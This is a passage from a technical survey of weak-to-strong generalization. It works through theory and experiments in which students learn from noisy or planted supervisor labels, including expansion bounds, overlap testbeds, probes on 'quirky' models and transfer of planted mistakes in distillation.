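where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of inputs with both signals, h the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the dimension of a patch. Oh and colleagues prove that above one constant the student's test error is close to zero, even though it fits the wrong labels too. Below another constant, its error is at least 12% of the share of hard-only inputs.

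Their simulations used 75, 2,000 and 20,000 weak labels. With 75 labels, the quantity was about 0.5, and the student fitted the labels perfectly but did no better than its supervisor on new inputs. With 2,000 labels, the quantity was about 13.5, and the student outperformed its supervisor after fitting the labels.

With 20,000 labels, data are abundant, and the student learns the signals before it memorizes the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point in training, the student agrees with every correct label and disagrees with every wrong one. At this stage in the simulation, its test accuracy was almost perfect, though it matched the weak labels only about as often as the supervisor was right. Further training made it fit more of the weak labels, and its test accuracy fell.

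Oh and colleagues observed this harm but didn't prove it. They suggest that once the student fits the correct labels well, those examples contribute little to the gradient, so the wrong labels on hard-only inputs dominate it and gradually undo what the student has learned about the hard signal. Surprisingly, 20,000 labels require early stopping when 2,000 don't, and without a proof it is unclear how general this is.

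They also tested the idea on handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to create hard signals, replaced the borders of the images with noise, and joined pairs of images that were both odd or both even. The task was to tell odd pairs from even ones. The student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. The rise and fall match the theory, but the evidence for the fall is weak because each figure averages only five runs and the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points.

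Yao and colleagues include this model among those in which a gain doesn't require pretraining, and their claim that pretraining is necessary covers only language models. Here, the student's architecture and the mixed inputs take the place of prior knowledge. The architecture lets the student represent both signs of the hard signal, and the mixed inputs provide enough correct labels to learn them. Without the mixed inputs, right and wrong labels on the hard signals would balance out, and training would not favor the correct ones.

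## Classification with planted easy and hard patterns

Oh and colleagues' student learned the hard signal because enough inputs also contained the easy one, which let the supervisor label them correctly. Expansion is a more general condition for this kind of transfer from examples with correct weak labels to examples without them. It requires only a definition of which inputs are neighbours, with no reference to signals or directions. Lang and colleagues developed the theory, and Shin and colleagues applied it to a testbed in which they control how many inputs contain both patterns.

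### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

Lang and colleagues allow any symmetric definition of neighbours, meaning that if A is a neighbour of B, then B is a neighbour of A. A film review's neighbours, for example, could be its paraphrases. A student is η-robust at an input if the probability that it labels a random neighbour differently from the input is at most η. If η is 0, the student must give every neighbour the same label as the input.

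Expansion compares two groups of inputs, A and B. They satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every subset U that contains more than a share q of B,

share of A that has a neighbour in U > c × share of B that U contains

For example, with c = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a subset containing 40% of B must have neighbours that make up more than 20% of A.

The theory is meant to explain how the student can correct wrong weak labels and how it can give right answers on examples the supervisor did not label. The two-word rule for film reviews leaves many reviews unlabelled. Earlier theory of rule-based supervision explained neither effect. Lang and colleagues show that if such a rule has an error of 10% on the reviews it labels, a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues allows the student an error of up to 36% on those reviews and counts every unlabelled review as a mistake.

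### The correction bound

The bound applies to the weakly labelled inputs of one true class. Let α be the supervisor's error on them, m the misfit, and r the share of these inputs where the student isn't robust.

With two possible labels, each disagreement between student and supervisor is either a correction or a new mistake. If k is the share of inputs that the student corrects, then

student's error = α + m − 2k

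In the ten-example toy case from the first section, α was 0.4, m was 0.3 and k was 0.2, which gives the student's error of 0.3. Nobody can observe k without true labels, so the proof has to find a minimum for it:

1. Take the correctly labelled inputs that the student also gets right and at which it is robust. If the student fits the weak labels well enough, these are more than a share q of all the correctly labelled inputs.
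2. By expansion, their neighbours include at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled inputs.
3. By robustness, the student gives these neighbours the same label. All the inputs belong to one class, so that label is right, and the student has corrected its supervisor.

Here B is the group of correctly labelled inputs and A the group of wrongly labelled ones. This reverses the usual informal description, which starts from the wrong labels and looks for correct neighbours. Working through the algebra gives

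student's error ≤ (m − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αr) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα)

The theorem also requires that the student disagrees with the weak label or isn't robust on at most a fraction 1 − q − α of the inputs.

A smaller misfit gives a better guarantee here, whereas in Charikar and colleagues' theorem a larger misfit implies a larger gain. The two results don't conflict, because expansion and robustness already ensure that the student corrects a certain number of its supervisor's mistakes. The less the student disagrees with its supervisor beyond those corrections, the fewer new mistakes it can have made.

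### Ten points and six links

An invented illustration makes the condition easier to see. Ten points all have the true label "favourable". The supervisor labels points 1 to 7 correctly and points 8, 9 and 10 wrongly, so α is 0.3. The neighbours are:

- Point 8: points 1 and 2
- Point 9: points 3 and 4
- Point 10: points 5 and 6
- Point 7: none

With q = 0.4, a set counts only if it contains at least three of the seven correctly labelled points, which leaves 99 sets. For each set size, the table shows the fewest wrongly labelled points that any set reaches, and the ratio of the share of wrongly labelled points reached to the share of correctly labelled points contained. The last two columns show the same values with the link between points 2 and 8 removed.

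| Points in the set | Number of sets | Fewest reached | Lowest ratio | Fewest reached without the link | Lowest ratio without the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 35 | 2 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 21 | 2 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 1.17 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 |

With all six links, c is 0.78, the smallest ratio in the fourth column. Without the minimum set size, c would be zero, because point 7 on its own reaches nothing. Removing the link lowers c to 0.58, so expansion with c = 0.7 no longer holds. It fails on just two sets: points 2, 3, 4 and 7, which reach only point 9, and points 2, 5, 6 and 7, which reach only point 10.

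If a student is robust everywhere and has a misfit of 0.3, the bound on its error is 0.2 with all six links, which guarantees a gain over the supervisor. Without the link, the bound is 0.33, which is too high to guarantee one.

The link matters because it forces a robust student to give points 1, 2 and 8 the same label. If the student copies the supervisor's mistake on point 8, it removes one disagreement with the weak labels but adds two, on points 1 and 2. The robust student that fits the weak labels best therefore gets all ten points right. Without the link, copying the mistake adds only one disagreement, on point 1, so a student can fit the weak labels equally well while getting points 1 and 8 wrong. Even this student makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor, so the bound is rather loose.

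A student that gives most neighbours the same label, but not all of them, in effect removes some of the links. For such students, Lang and colleagues assume robust expansion, which means that neighbourhoods stay large even after losing any small share η of the links, weighted by how common the inputs are. The student then only has to be η-robust on most inputs, meaning that no more than a share η of an input's neighbours get a different label from the input. For example, if a random input and a random neighbour get different labels 1% of the time, the student is 0.1-robust on at least 90% of inputs.

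### Examples without weak labels

The argument for unlabelled examples is similar. If a robust student is wrong on an unlabelled review, it is also wrong on that review's correctly labelled neighbours, so it disagrees with their weak labels. A student with few disagreements can therefore be wrong on only a few unlabelled reviews, provided that sets of such mistakes have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

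Lang and colleagues get a tighter bound by also assuming that the unlabelled reviews the student gets right have enough *wrongly* labelled neighbours. The student then corrects these neighbours, which accounts for some of its disagreements and leaves fewer that could come from mistakes. If c is the same for both kinds of expansion and the student is robust everywhere, its error on the unlabelled reviews is at most the larger of q and (m − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)).

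This bound includes as a special case an older result from Blum and Mitchell's 1998 co-training model, in which each input has two parts that are independent once the true class is known. The supervisor receives one part and the student receives the other. Expansion then holds with c = 1 and q = 0, and the bound becomes (m − α)/(1 − 2α). For example, if the supervisor's error is 20% and the misfit is 26%, the student's error is at most 10%. The student can't copy the supervisor's mistakes because it doesn't receive the part of the input that caused them.

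### Checking expansion on film reviews

For real film reviews, Lang and colleagues can only approximate the lowest ratio among the sets that the student's class can produce. They train a student on a random sample of weakly labelled reviews, see which reviews it gets right or wrong, and compute the ratio for the resulting set. They repeat this with other samples and keep the lowest ratio.

The check requires true labels, to separate correct weak labels from wrong ones, and neighbours, which Lang and colleagues generate with a paraphrasing model. To get a neighbour without a weak label, they prevent the model from writing "incredible" or "horrible". To get a correctly labelled neighbour for a wrongly labelled review, they ask GPT-4 to paraphrase a sentence to include the word that fits the review's true class.

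They prove that, with enough data, a sample is unlikely to make the expansion of these sets look much larger than it is. But the search covers only a few sets, so it can miss the worst one and overestimate c. The paraphrases lower the estimate, because a review usually has many more neighbours than the one the procedure generates.

The table shows the results for reviews with weak labels. The misfits and the student's errors are the worst of five training runs.

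| True class | Supervisor's error | Measured c | Misfit | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Favourable | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student outperformed its supervisor on unfavourable reviews, where the bound guaranteed a gain, and did slightly worse than its supervisor on favourable ones, where it guaranteed none. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish the two cases, but the evidence is only one success and one failure on a single dataset. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean the student should fail. With the c and α measured for favourable reviews, the bound would be 0.44 even for a student that made no mistakes.

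The published bounds match the formula with r set to zero, which assumes that the student is robust everywhere. For unfavourable reviews this assumption probably matters little, since the bound would still guarantee a gain if the student weren't robust on a quarter of them. The bound would also guarantee a gain if the true c were 0.6 instead of 0.85.

On reviews without weak labels, the student's error was 16% for unfavourable reviews and 29% for favourable ones, below the bounds of 37% and 33%. Without the extra assumption about wrongly labelled neighbours, the bounds would have been about 84% and 58%, which is worse than guessing. The bound for unfavourable reviews is fragile because the measured expansion from unlabelled reviews to correctly labelled ones was only 0.16, so the theorem applies only if the student is robust on about 98% of the unlabelled reviews.

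### Overlap as a route for expansion

Shin and colleagues use the same theory but specify that the expansion goes from correctly labelled overlapping inputs, which contain both easy and hard patterns, to wrongly labelled hard-only inputs.

Let ε be the supervisor's error on hard-only inputs and m the student's misfit there. Among the correctly labelled overlapping inputs, let e be the share on which the student disagrees with the weak label and r the share at which it isn't robust. The theorem says that

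student's error on hard-only inputs ≤ m + ε − 2cε(1 − e − r)

This is the earlier accounting identity with a lower bound in place of the number of corrections. If the supervisor is guessing (ε = m = 0.5), c = 0.9, and e = r = 0.05, the student's error is at most 19%.

Shin and colleagues present the theorem as showing that the gain depends on overlap density, but the formula doesn't include the share of overlapping inputs. With the same c, e and r, the bound is the same whether 1% or 50% of the inputs overlap. They expect the share to matter for a less formal reason, which is that the labels on hard-only inputs are so noisy that the student can learn the hard pattern only from overlapping inputs, so it needs enough of them.

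### The Gaussian testbed

Each input in the testbed has 20 easy and 20 hard features. Each feature's mean in one class is the negative of its mean in the other. The hard features have a mean of zero in easy-only inputs, the easy features have a mean of zero in hard-only inputs, and overlapping inputs keep both sets of means. All 40 features have Gaussian noise with a variance of 5. Both models are logistic regressions, and the supervisor gets zeros in place of the hard features.

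In the main experiment, Shin and colleagues use 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only inputs and add overlapping inputs five at a time. They describe three regimes. With very few overlapping inputs, the student does poorly on the hard pattern and may do worse than its supervisor on the easy one. As overlap increases, the student's accuracy improves rapidly, and with still more overlap it approaches that of a student trained on true labels. Most of the gain comes from hard-only inputs. The student also goes from less accurate than its supervisor to more accurate on overlapping inputs, but only comes to match it on easy-only inputs.

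The published accuracies are in plots, but a rough calculation shows about how large they should be. It assumes means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best possible supervisor, and a simplified student. This student flips the sign of each input that has a negative weak label, averages all the inputs, and uses the average as its weights.

| Overlapping inputs in training | Easy-only accuracy | Hard-only accuracy | Overlapping accuracy |
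|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 62% | 77% |
| 25 | 77% | 69% | 89% |
| 100 | 81% | 73% | 93% |
| Unlimited | 83% | 74% | 95% |
| Supervisor | 88% | 50% | 88% |

This reproduces most of the reported pattern. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor start to label noise, but this result suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the student has too little data. In the main experiment it trains only on the overlapping inputs, and five examples are very few for 40 weights.

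The student trains only on these data, so raising the overlap also adds data. To separate the two effects, Shin and colleagues also train the student on easy-only inputs alone or hard-only inputs alone. Adding more of either produces no gain, so the amount of data alone isn't a sufficient explanation. But this result was nearly certain in advance, because easy-only inputs contain no information about the hard pattern and the weak labels on hard-only inputs are random.

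### When more overlap leads to copying

The student's training method matters more than this account of overlap suggests. The supervisor's label is a fixed function of the easy features, which the student also has. If the student is a logistic regression trained to convergence on unlimited overlapping inputs, with no penalty on large weights, it would therefore ignore the hard features and reproduce its supervisor exactly. Its accuracy on hard-only inputs would fall back to 50%. Shin and colleagues report no such fall, but a limited number of examples or a penalty can prevent it, as in the linear models discussed earlier.

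A student given only the hard features couldn't copy its supervisor. In overlapping inputs, the noise in the easy features is independent of the noise in the hard ones, so this setup would be Blum and Mitchell's co-training model. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the student's accuracy on hard-only inputs would approach 88% as overlap increased. Giving it the easy features too would eventually reduce that accuracy to 50%, even though it could still represent everything it could before.

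The theorem's robustness condition excludes the copying student. If an overlapping input and a hard-only input are neighbours because they share a hard pattern, a student that ignores the pattern will often label them differently. The theorem therefore assumes that the student uses the hard pattern consistently and doesn't explain why training would produce such a student.

*The Overlap Paradigm*, a later forum post that implements Shin and colleagues' algorithms, recommends designing datasets to maximize overlap density. But based on the copying argument, adding overlapping examples may help only while something stops the student from fitting the easy pattern too closely, at least for simple students like these.

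### Finding the overlapping inputs

To estimate which inputs overlap, Shin and colleagues propose an algorithm with two steps:

1. Classify the inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence as hard-only.
2. Among the remaining inputs, compute each one's similarity to the hard-only inputs, and classify the most similar ones as overlapping.

Both thresholds come from change-point detection, a method that looks for a break in the sorted scores.

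Shin and colleagues report no detection accuracy for their planted testbed, although such a testbed is ideal for measuring it, and they assume perfect detection in the main experiment. Their theoretical guarantee for the first step assumes that the easy features of a hard-only input are exactly zero, which makes the supervisor's confidence exactly 50%. In the testbed those features contain noise, so the supervisor can be confident about an input with no easy pattern. With means between 0 and 1, even the best threshold would classify only about 63% of inputs correctly, averaged over those with and without the easy pattern.

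The second step has a similar problem. The theorem bounds the probability that an easy-only input is at least as similar to a hard-only input as an overlapping input is. With the same means, the bound is 99%, so it guarantees almost nothing. The actual probability is about 44%. Larger means would make both steps more accurate.

Shin and colleagues simulated detection errors by replacing a chosen share of the student's overlapping inputs with hard-only or easy-only ones. Hard-only inputs did the most damage because their labels are random. Easy-only inputs were nearly harmless at low error rates, but performance dropped sharply once they reached 30% of the training data. The researchers attribute this drop to the student relying too heavily on the easy features, which is a mild form of the copying problem.

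Choosing between sources of data requires less precision than classifying individual inputs. In another simulation, one source had 80% overlap and four others had between 5% and 20%. In each of 50 rounds, an algorithm added a bonus to the estimated overlap of sources it had rarely tried, then took 100 inputs from the source with the highest total. It increasingly chose the best source, and the resulting student outperformed one trained on randomly chosen sources. The choice was easy, though, because the best source had at least four times as much overlap as any other, and even a poor detector can reveal a difference that large over many inputs.

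### Does the testbed build in its result?

The experimenter writes inputs as separate easy and hard blocks and hides the hard block from the supervisor, so the student can learn the hard pattern only from overlapping inputs, which contain both patterns. The finding that overlap helps the student on hard-only inputs therefore follows almost directly from the design.

Shin and colleagues acknowledge that real features don't divide neatly into such blocks and that the true mechanism is probably more complex, perhaps with several levels of difficulty. Their main defence is that estimated overlap often tracks the student's improvement on natural datasets too. This reasonably answers the charge that the mechanism exists only in the testbed, but it doesn't make the synthetic result stronger evidence for the mechanism.

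The testbed is more useful for questions whose answers the blocks don't determine, such as how many overlapping inputs a student needs, how many detection errors it tolerates, and when it starts copying. A harder test of the mechanism would give the supervisor all 40 features but too little data or capacity to use the hard ones, so the division between easy and hard patterns would emerge from training. Lang and colleagues' experiment on film reviews comes closer, because they planted only the supervisor's rule and the relation between reviews came from natural language.

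## Pretrained models with planted cues and errors

Lang and colleagues planted a supervisor but used existing film reviews and student features. Other researchers have taken the same approach with pretrained models, planting, for example, a mistake that occurs in one output in five or a background that usually reveals the right answer. They know which examples contain the mistake and can change its frequency while holding everything else fixed, but they don't control the student's representation. In the regression testbeds, the gain depended on how much of the truth and of the supervisor's error the student could express. For a pretrained model, both amounts depend on features that nobody chose, so an experimenter has to estimate them or work without knowing them.

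### Errors with the same rate but different patterns

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested whether it matters which examples a supervisor gets wrong at a fixed error rate. Their simplest test used the features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for science questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier on the first k of those features, and the student was a linear classifier on all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisor learned from 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions. The student barely improved on the supervisor.

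The researchers then replaced the weak labels with true labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the weak labels' error rate. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

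A student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly had little chance of improving on it. Fine-tuned language models also responded to the pattern of errors, which is more informative. Burns and colleagues matched the error rate of a real small supervisor but placed the mistakes on random questions, on the longest or shortest ones, or on those where the ceiling model was least sure or most confidently right. The students' accuracy varied widely depending on where the mistakes fell. Students learned mistakes on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes. When the mistakes were random, accuracy often kept rising throughout training.

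### Putting the weak label in the prompt

The same researchers also made imitation as easy as possible by ending every question with the supervisor's answer: "I think this is correct. What do you think?" (or "incorrect"). The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, with a stated uncertainty of 0.003.

The questions hadn't changed, so the student could presumably represent the true answers as well as before. The extra sentence let it represent the supervisor's errors too, as in the second row of the worked regression example, where the gain also disappears. The result therefore supports Charikar and colleagues' explanation.

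A possible confound is that an opinion in the prompt may sway a language model even before any training. A control with randomly chosen opinions would help separate this effect from the effect of training.

Burns and colleagues also tried a confidence loss, which is meant to discourage imitation. It trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, up to 75% of the weight goes to the student's own answer. On the ordinary tasks, the loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student. With the weak label in the prompt, the average PGR was only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108. The loss still helped on several tasks, but it can't do much once the student's own answer already copies the supervisor's.

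On the ordinary tasks, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their main results too optimistic, because a future model trained on large amounts of human text could find human mistakes very easy to predict.

### Whether the truth survives in the model

A model that outputs a planted mistake may still compute the right answer internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to make planted mistakes. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 yes-or-no datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice", but followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, Bob's rule counted a sum as correct if its first digit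 was one too high. On pairs of sentences, Bob's label for whether one contradicted the other was based on the presence of words such as "not" and "never".

The researchers then trained probes, which are linear classifiers on the model's internal activations at a single layer. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the examples, with Alice in the prompt and correct labels, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. For addition problems, for instance, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number.

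Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when it didn't also have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

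The researchers had the correct labels, so they could also check how well the features express the truth. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. The models therefore still contained nearly all the relevant information when they gave wrong answers, and most of the transferred probe's shortfall came from picking a slightly wrong combination of features. This is about as close as anyone can get to checking realizability in a model whose features nobody designed.

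Results varied widely around the averages. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong output instead. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. The models had trouble learning the planted mistakes at all on two datasets, about capital cities and book authors. The floor and ceiling were almost equal there, so the method's PGR values of −1.03 and −2.76 are meaningless.

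The main limitation for weak-to-strong training is that these probes never learned from a wrong label, because their supervisor in effect labels easy questions correctly and hard ones not at all. Training also rewarded the models for learning both Bob's mistakes and the correct answers. A model trained only on the mistakes might not preserve the truth as well. The best method also recovered less of the gap when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights (69%) than when they made only small, restricted changes to them (76%).

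### A cue that misleads in a minority of images

Later work on images again trains the student only on the supervisor's labels, this time with a misleading cue planted in the data. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Images that break this pattern, such as a waterbird on land, form the minority group. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study what happens when the minority group's share differs between the supervisor's training data and the student's.

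Their theory is about regression. The truth depends only on core features (the bird), and both models can represent it exactly. The supervisor's errors come from noise in its true labels, and it can mistakenly let its answer depend on group features (the background). The simplest case is a student with unlimited weak labels whose own features carry no information about the group. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

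supervisor's error = p + m(t − a)²

student's error = 1 + m(b − a)²

where a, b and t are the minority's shares in the supervisor's data, the student's data and the test. The number of group features that the supervisor uses is p − 1, and m measures how far apart the two groups are.

A straight line fitted to noisy points is most reliable at the average of those points. Similarly, the supervisor is most reliable at the mix of groups in its own training data. The student can't represent how the supervisor's behaviour depends on the group, so it learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the student's data. If that data has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data, the student inherits the supervisor's most reliable estimate.

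Suppose a = 0.4, t = 0.5, p = 2 and m = 20. The supervisor's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its data have the same mix as the supervisor's, 1.2 if they are balanced, and 2.8 if the minority's share is 0.1. In the last case the student does worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels wouldn't help.

However, this predicted loss depends on a questionable step in the proof. Liu and colleagues assign each input to one of two groups, but they calculate the spread of the group features as if both groups had the same average. The distance between the groups adds to that spread, which makes the supervisor's estimates more precise. Redoing the example with the larger spread gives an error of about 2.07 for the supervisor and 1.31 for the student, so the student improves on its supervisor. The gain still shrinks as b moves away from a, but in this simplest case the student never does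 worse than its supervisor on a balanced test.

### The image experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets.

| Dataset | What usually goes together | Minority's share in the original training data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird and background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender in photographs of faces | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Type of object and background | 0% |
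| BG-COCO, built by the researchers | Cat or dog, and indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |

The researchers used five pretrained image models, froze their features and trained only the final classifier. They paired the models, with the less accurate one as the supervisor, and kept only the pairs in which the same model was more accurate across settings. They varied the minority's share by drawing examples from the original data and from a balanced set, and tested on balanced data.

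When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the average gain rose as the student's data became more balanced. This agrees with the theory but isn't a strong test of it, because most people would expect balanced data to help anyway. The results are more revealing for supervisors that had learned from the original, imbalanced data. The gain was then positive on all four datasets when the student's data had the same imbalance, and it fell as the student's data became more balanced. Accuracy on the worst-off group showed the same pattern on the three datasets that have such a group.

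Something simpler could also explain this result. A supervisor that relies on the background mislabels many minority images, so adding such images to the student's data adds wrong labels. In the theory, the supervisor has no systematic bias, because its errors average out to zero over draws of the label noise. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the practical conclusion, that balancing the student's data can backfire, than for the theory's mechanism. The values of p and m are unknown for these image models, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the formula.

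### Retraining on the confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know which images are in the minority. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, it selects the examples on which the student is most confident and retrains the student on their weak labels with a different loss. If r is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, ordinary cross-entropy is −log r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. The replacement is

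(1 − r^q)/q

with q between 0 and 1, which never exceeds 1/q. For a weak label to which the student gives a probability of 0.001, cross-entropy is 6.9, while the replacement with q = 0.5 is 1.9. A confident student therefore comes under less pressure to adopt a wrong label.

The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair, dataset and setting. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. All three failures had an imbalanced supervisor and involved the image model MAE.

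Selecting confident examples matters most when the supervisor's data are imbalanced and the student's are balanced. In that setting, using all the examples lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1 point. Selection tends to remove minority images, which brings the student's mix closer to the supervisor's. The removed images are also the ones with the least reliable labels, and accuracy on the worst-off group still improved on average.

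### A planted mistake in generated lists

Burns and colleagues' results suggest that a student will copy a mistake that is easy to learn. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plants mistakes in generated text and finds that whether the student copies them within a given amount of training also depends on the training objective. Because its teachers are larger than its students (4 billion parameters against 1.7 billion in one pair), the experiment tests whether a mistake passes from teacher to student, not weak-to-strong gain.

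In the main task, a model receives eight items, such as products that match a shopping query, and must return a list with a score for each. A program can check whether the list is complete, so the error rate doesn't depend on human labels. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on a set of lists, about 20% of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then stopped early in 19–22% of the lists they generated, while the students initially did so in at most 1 of 808.

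In both training methods, the student writes a list and the teacher evaluates it token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The methods differ in which token the student learns from:

- **Forward KL:** At each position in the student's text, the teacher's probabilities determine a randomly drawn token, and the student learns to make that token more likely.
- **Reverse KL:** The student's own token becomes more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

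Both objectives are at their minimum when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so with perfect training both would transfer the mistake. The difference is in how fast this happens. Let p be the student's probability of stopping early and q the teacher's. If each decision had its own adjustable score, the student's log-odds of stopping early, log(p/(1 − p)), would change in proportion to

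forward KL: 2(q − p)

reverse KL: 2p(1 − p) × (teacher's log-odds − student's log-odds)

The factor p makes reverse KL slow for rare behaviour, because a student that almost never stops early produces almost no early stops for the teacher to score. The table shows the initial push for a teacher with q = 0.2.

| Student's starting probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.399 | 0.008 |
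| 1% | 0.380 | 0.064 |
| 3% | 0.340 | 0.122 |
| 10% | 0.200 | 0.146 |

Li and colleagues trained students from four families of openly available language models for 42 steps, with 128 prompts per step.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Increase under forward KL, in points | Increase under reverse KL, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 19.4% | 13.4 | Under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
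| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 22.0% | 19.7 | Under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

The students also learned under reverse KL. In the Qwen3 pair, the divergence from the teacher fell by about 9% over the rest of the text, but by less than 1% at the point where the list could end early. Under forward KL it fell by 72–80% at that point. Students trained with reverse KL also did not pick up the mistake when the researchers raised the teacher's error rate to 78%.

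### Changing the gradient at one decision

To test whether the size of the push explains the difference, Li and colleagues changed it directly. The decision after the seventh item makes up 0.6% of the positions in the Qwen3 student's text. It contributes 5–14% of the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each training update, under forward KL, but only about 0.1% under reverse KL.

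They used a version of reverse KL that calculates the gradient for every possible token, so the result didn't depend on whether the student happened to write the mistake. At the decision after the seventh item, they enlarged the gradient to the size it would have under forward KL, without changing its direction or the gradient anywhere else. The share of lists that ended early rose from 0.05% to 20% for Qwen3 and from 0 to 24% for Llama. For Qwen3, just tripling the original gradient at that decision raised the share to 7%.

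They also did the reverse and shrank forward KL's gradient at the decision to its size under reverse KL. The mistake disappeared in the Llama student but still reached 9% in the Qwen3 student, about half the usual rate. A large gradient at the decision is therefore enough to transfer the mistake in both pairs, but it is necessary only in the Llama pair. In Qwen3, updates at other positions also made early stopping more likely.

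The lack of a known representation matters here because the formulas treat each decision separately, but in a neural network every update changes weights that affect other decisions too. Li and colleagues found that the formulas correctly predict which objective transfers the mistake and where training ends up, but not how fast it gets there.

They built a case in which a student that learns one behaviour from its teacher also picks up another. The student often ran past the end of the list, and training under reverse KL taught it to stop. When the teacher had the planted mistake, the student also began to stop too early, in 9% of lists. A teacher without the mistake corrected the overrun just as well, and its student almost never stopped early.

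### A delay that can end

Reverse KL delays the mistake but doesn't reliably prevent it. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3 student for 210 steps, three of eight runs ended up making the mistake about as often as the teacher, and the other five almost never made it. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs learned the mistake.

A student that already makes the mistake occasionally gets much less protection. The Qwen3 student's error rate rose by only 1 point in 42 steps when it started at 0.05%, but by about 12 points when it started at 0.11% and about 20 when it started at 1.3%. The starting rate at which protection weakened was somewhat higher for a Qwen3.5 student, between 0.09% and 0.33%. A few hundred samples without a particular mistake are therefore not enough to show that a student is safe from it.

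Reverse KL is also the direction that Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't explain the delay. These students can represent the mistake, so the theorem doesn't guarantee them a gain. The delay is more like the effect of early stopping in the random-feature models.

Li and colleagues leave open whether reverse KL also delays good behaviour that the student rarely shows. If it does, using reverse KL in weak-to-strong training would slow down learning from the supervisor's correct labels as well as its mistakes.

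Evaluators often have a model pick its most likely token at every step, and this test can also miss the mistake. A Qwen3 student tested this way produced almost only valid lists, even when it stopped early about as often as its teacher in randomly sampled outputs.

The delay may not apply to a teacher's natural habits. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Li and colleagues looked at phrases that the teacher used more often than the student. Of these, 1,248 didn't appear in any of the student's 1,024 initial samples, yet after training with reverse KL, the student had typically closed 97% of the gap with the teacher in how often it used them. How rare a phrase was initially barely predicted whether the student would adopt it. But the training budget was about 57 times larger than in the list experiments, and most of the phrases were new combinations of words the student already used, so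 it is unclear which difference matters.

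## How far the findings carry over to pretrained language models

Several researchers who tested a theory on planted data also tested it on natural data, often with nearly the same training procedure. Comparing the two halves of such a paper is the most direct way to see how much of a planted finding carries over. Four things might carry over:

- the sign of the gain, i.e. whether the student beats its supervisor at all
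- the ranking of supervisors, i.e. which of them produces the best student
- a threshold, such as the amount of pretraining at which gains begin
- the magnitude of the gain

A theory can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, it may correctly predict a gain on every dataset but overstate the size of the gain by a factor of two.

### Choosing a supervisor for a molecular model

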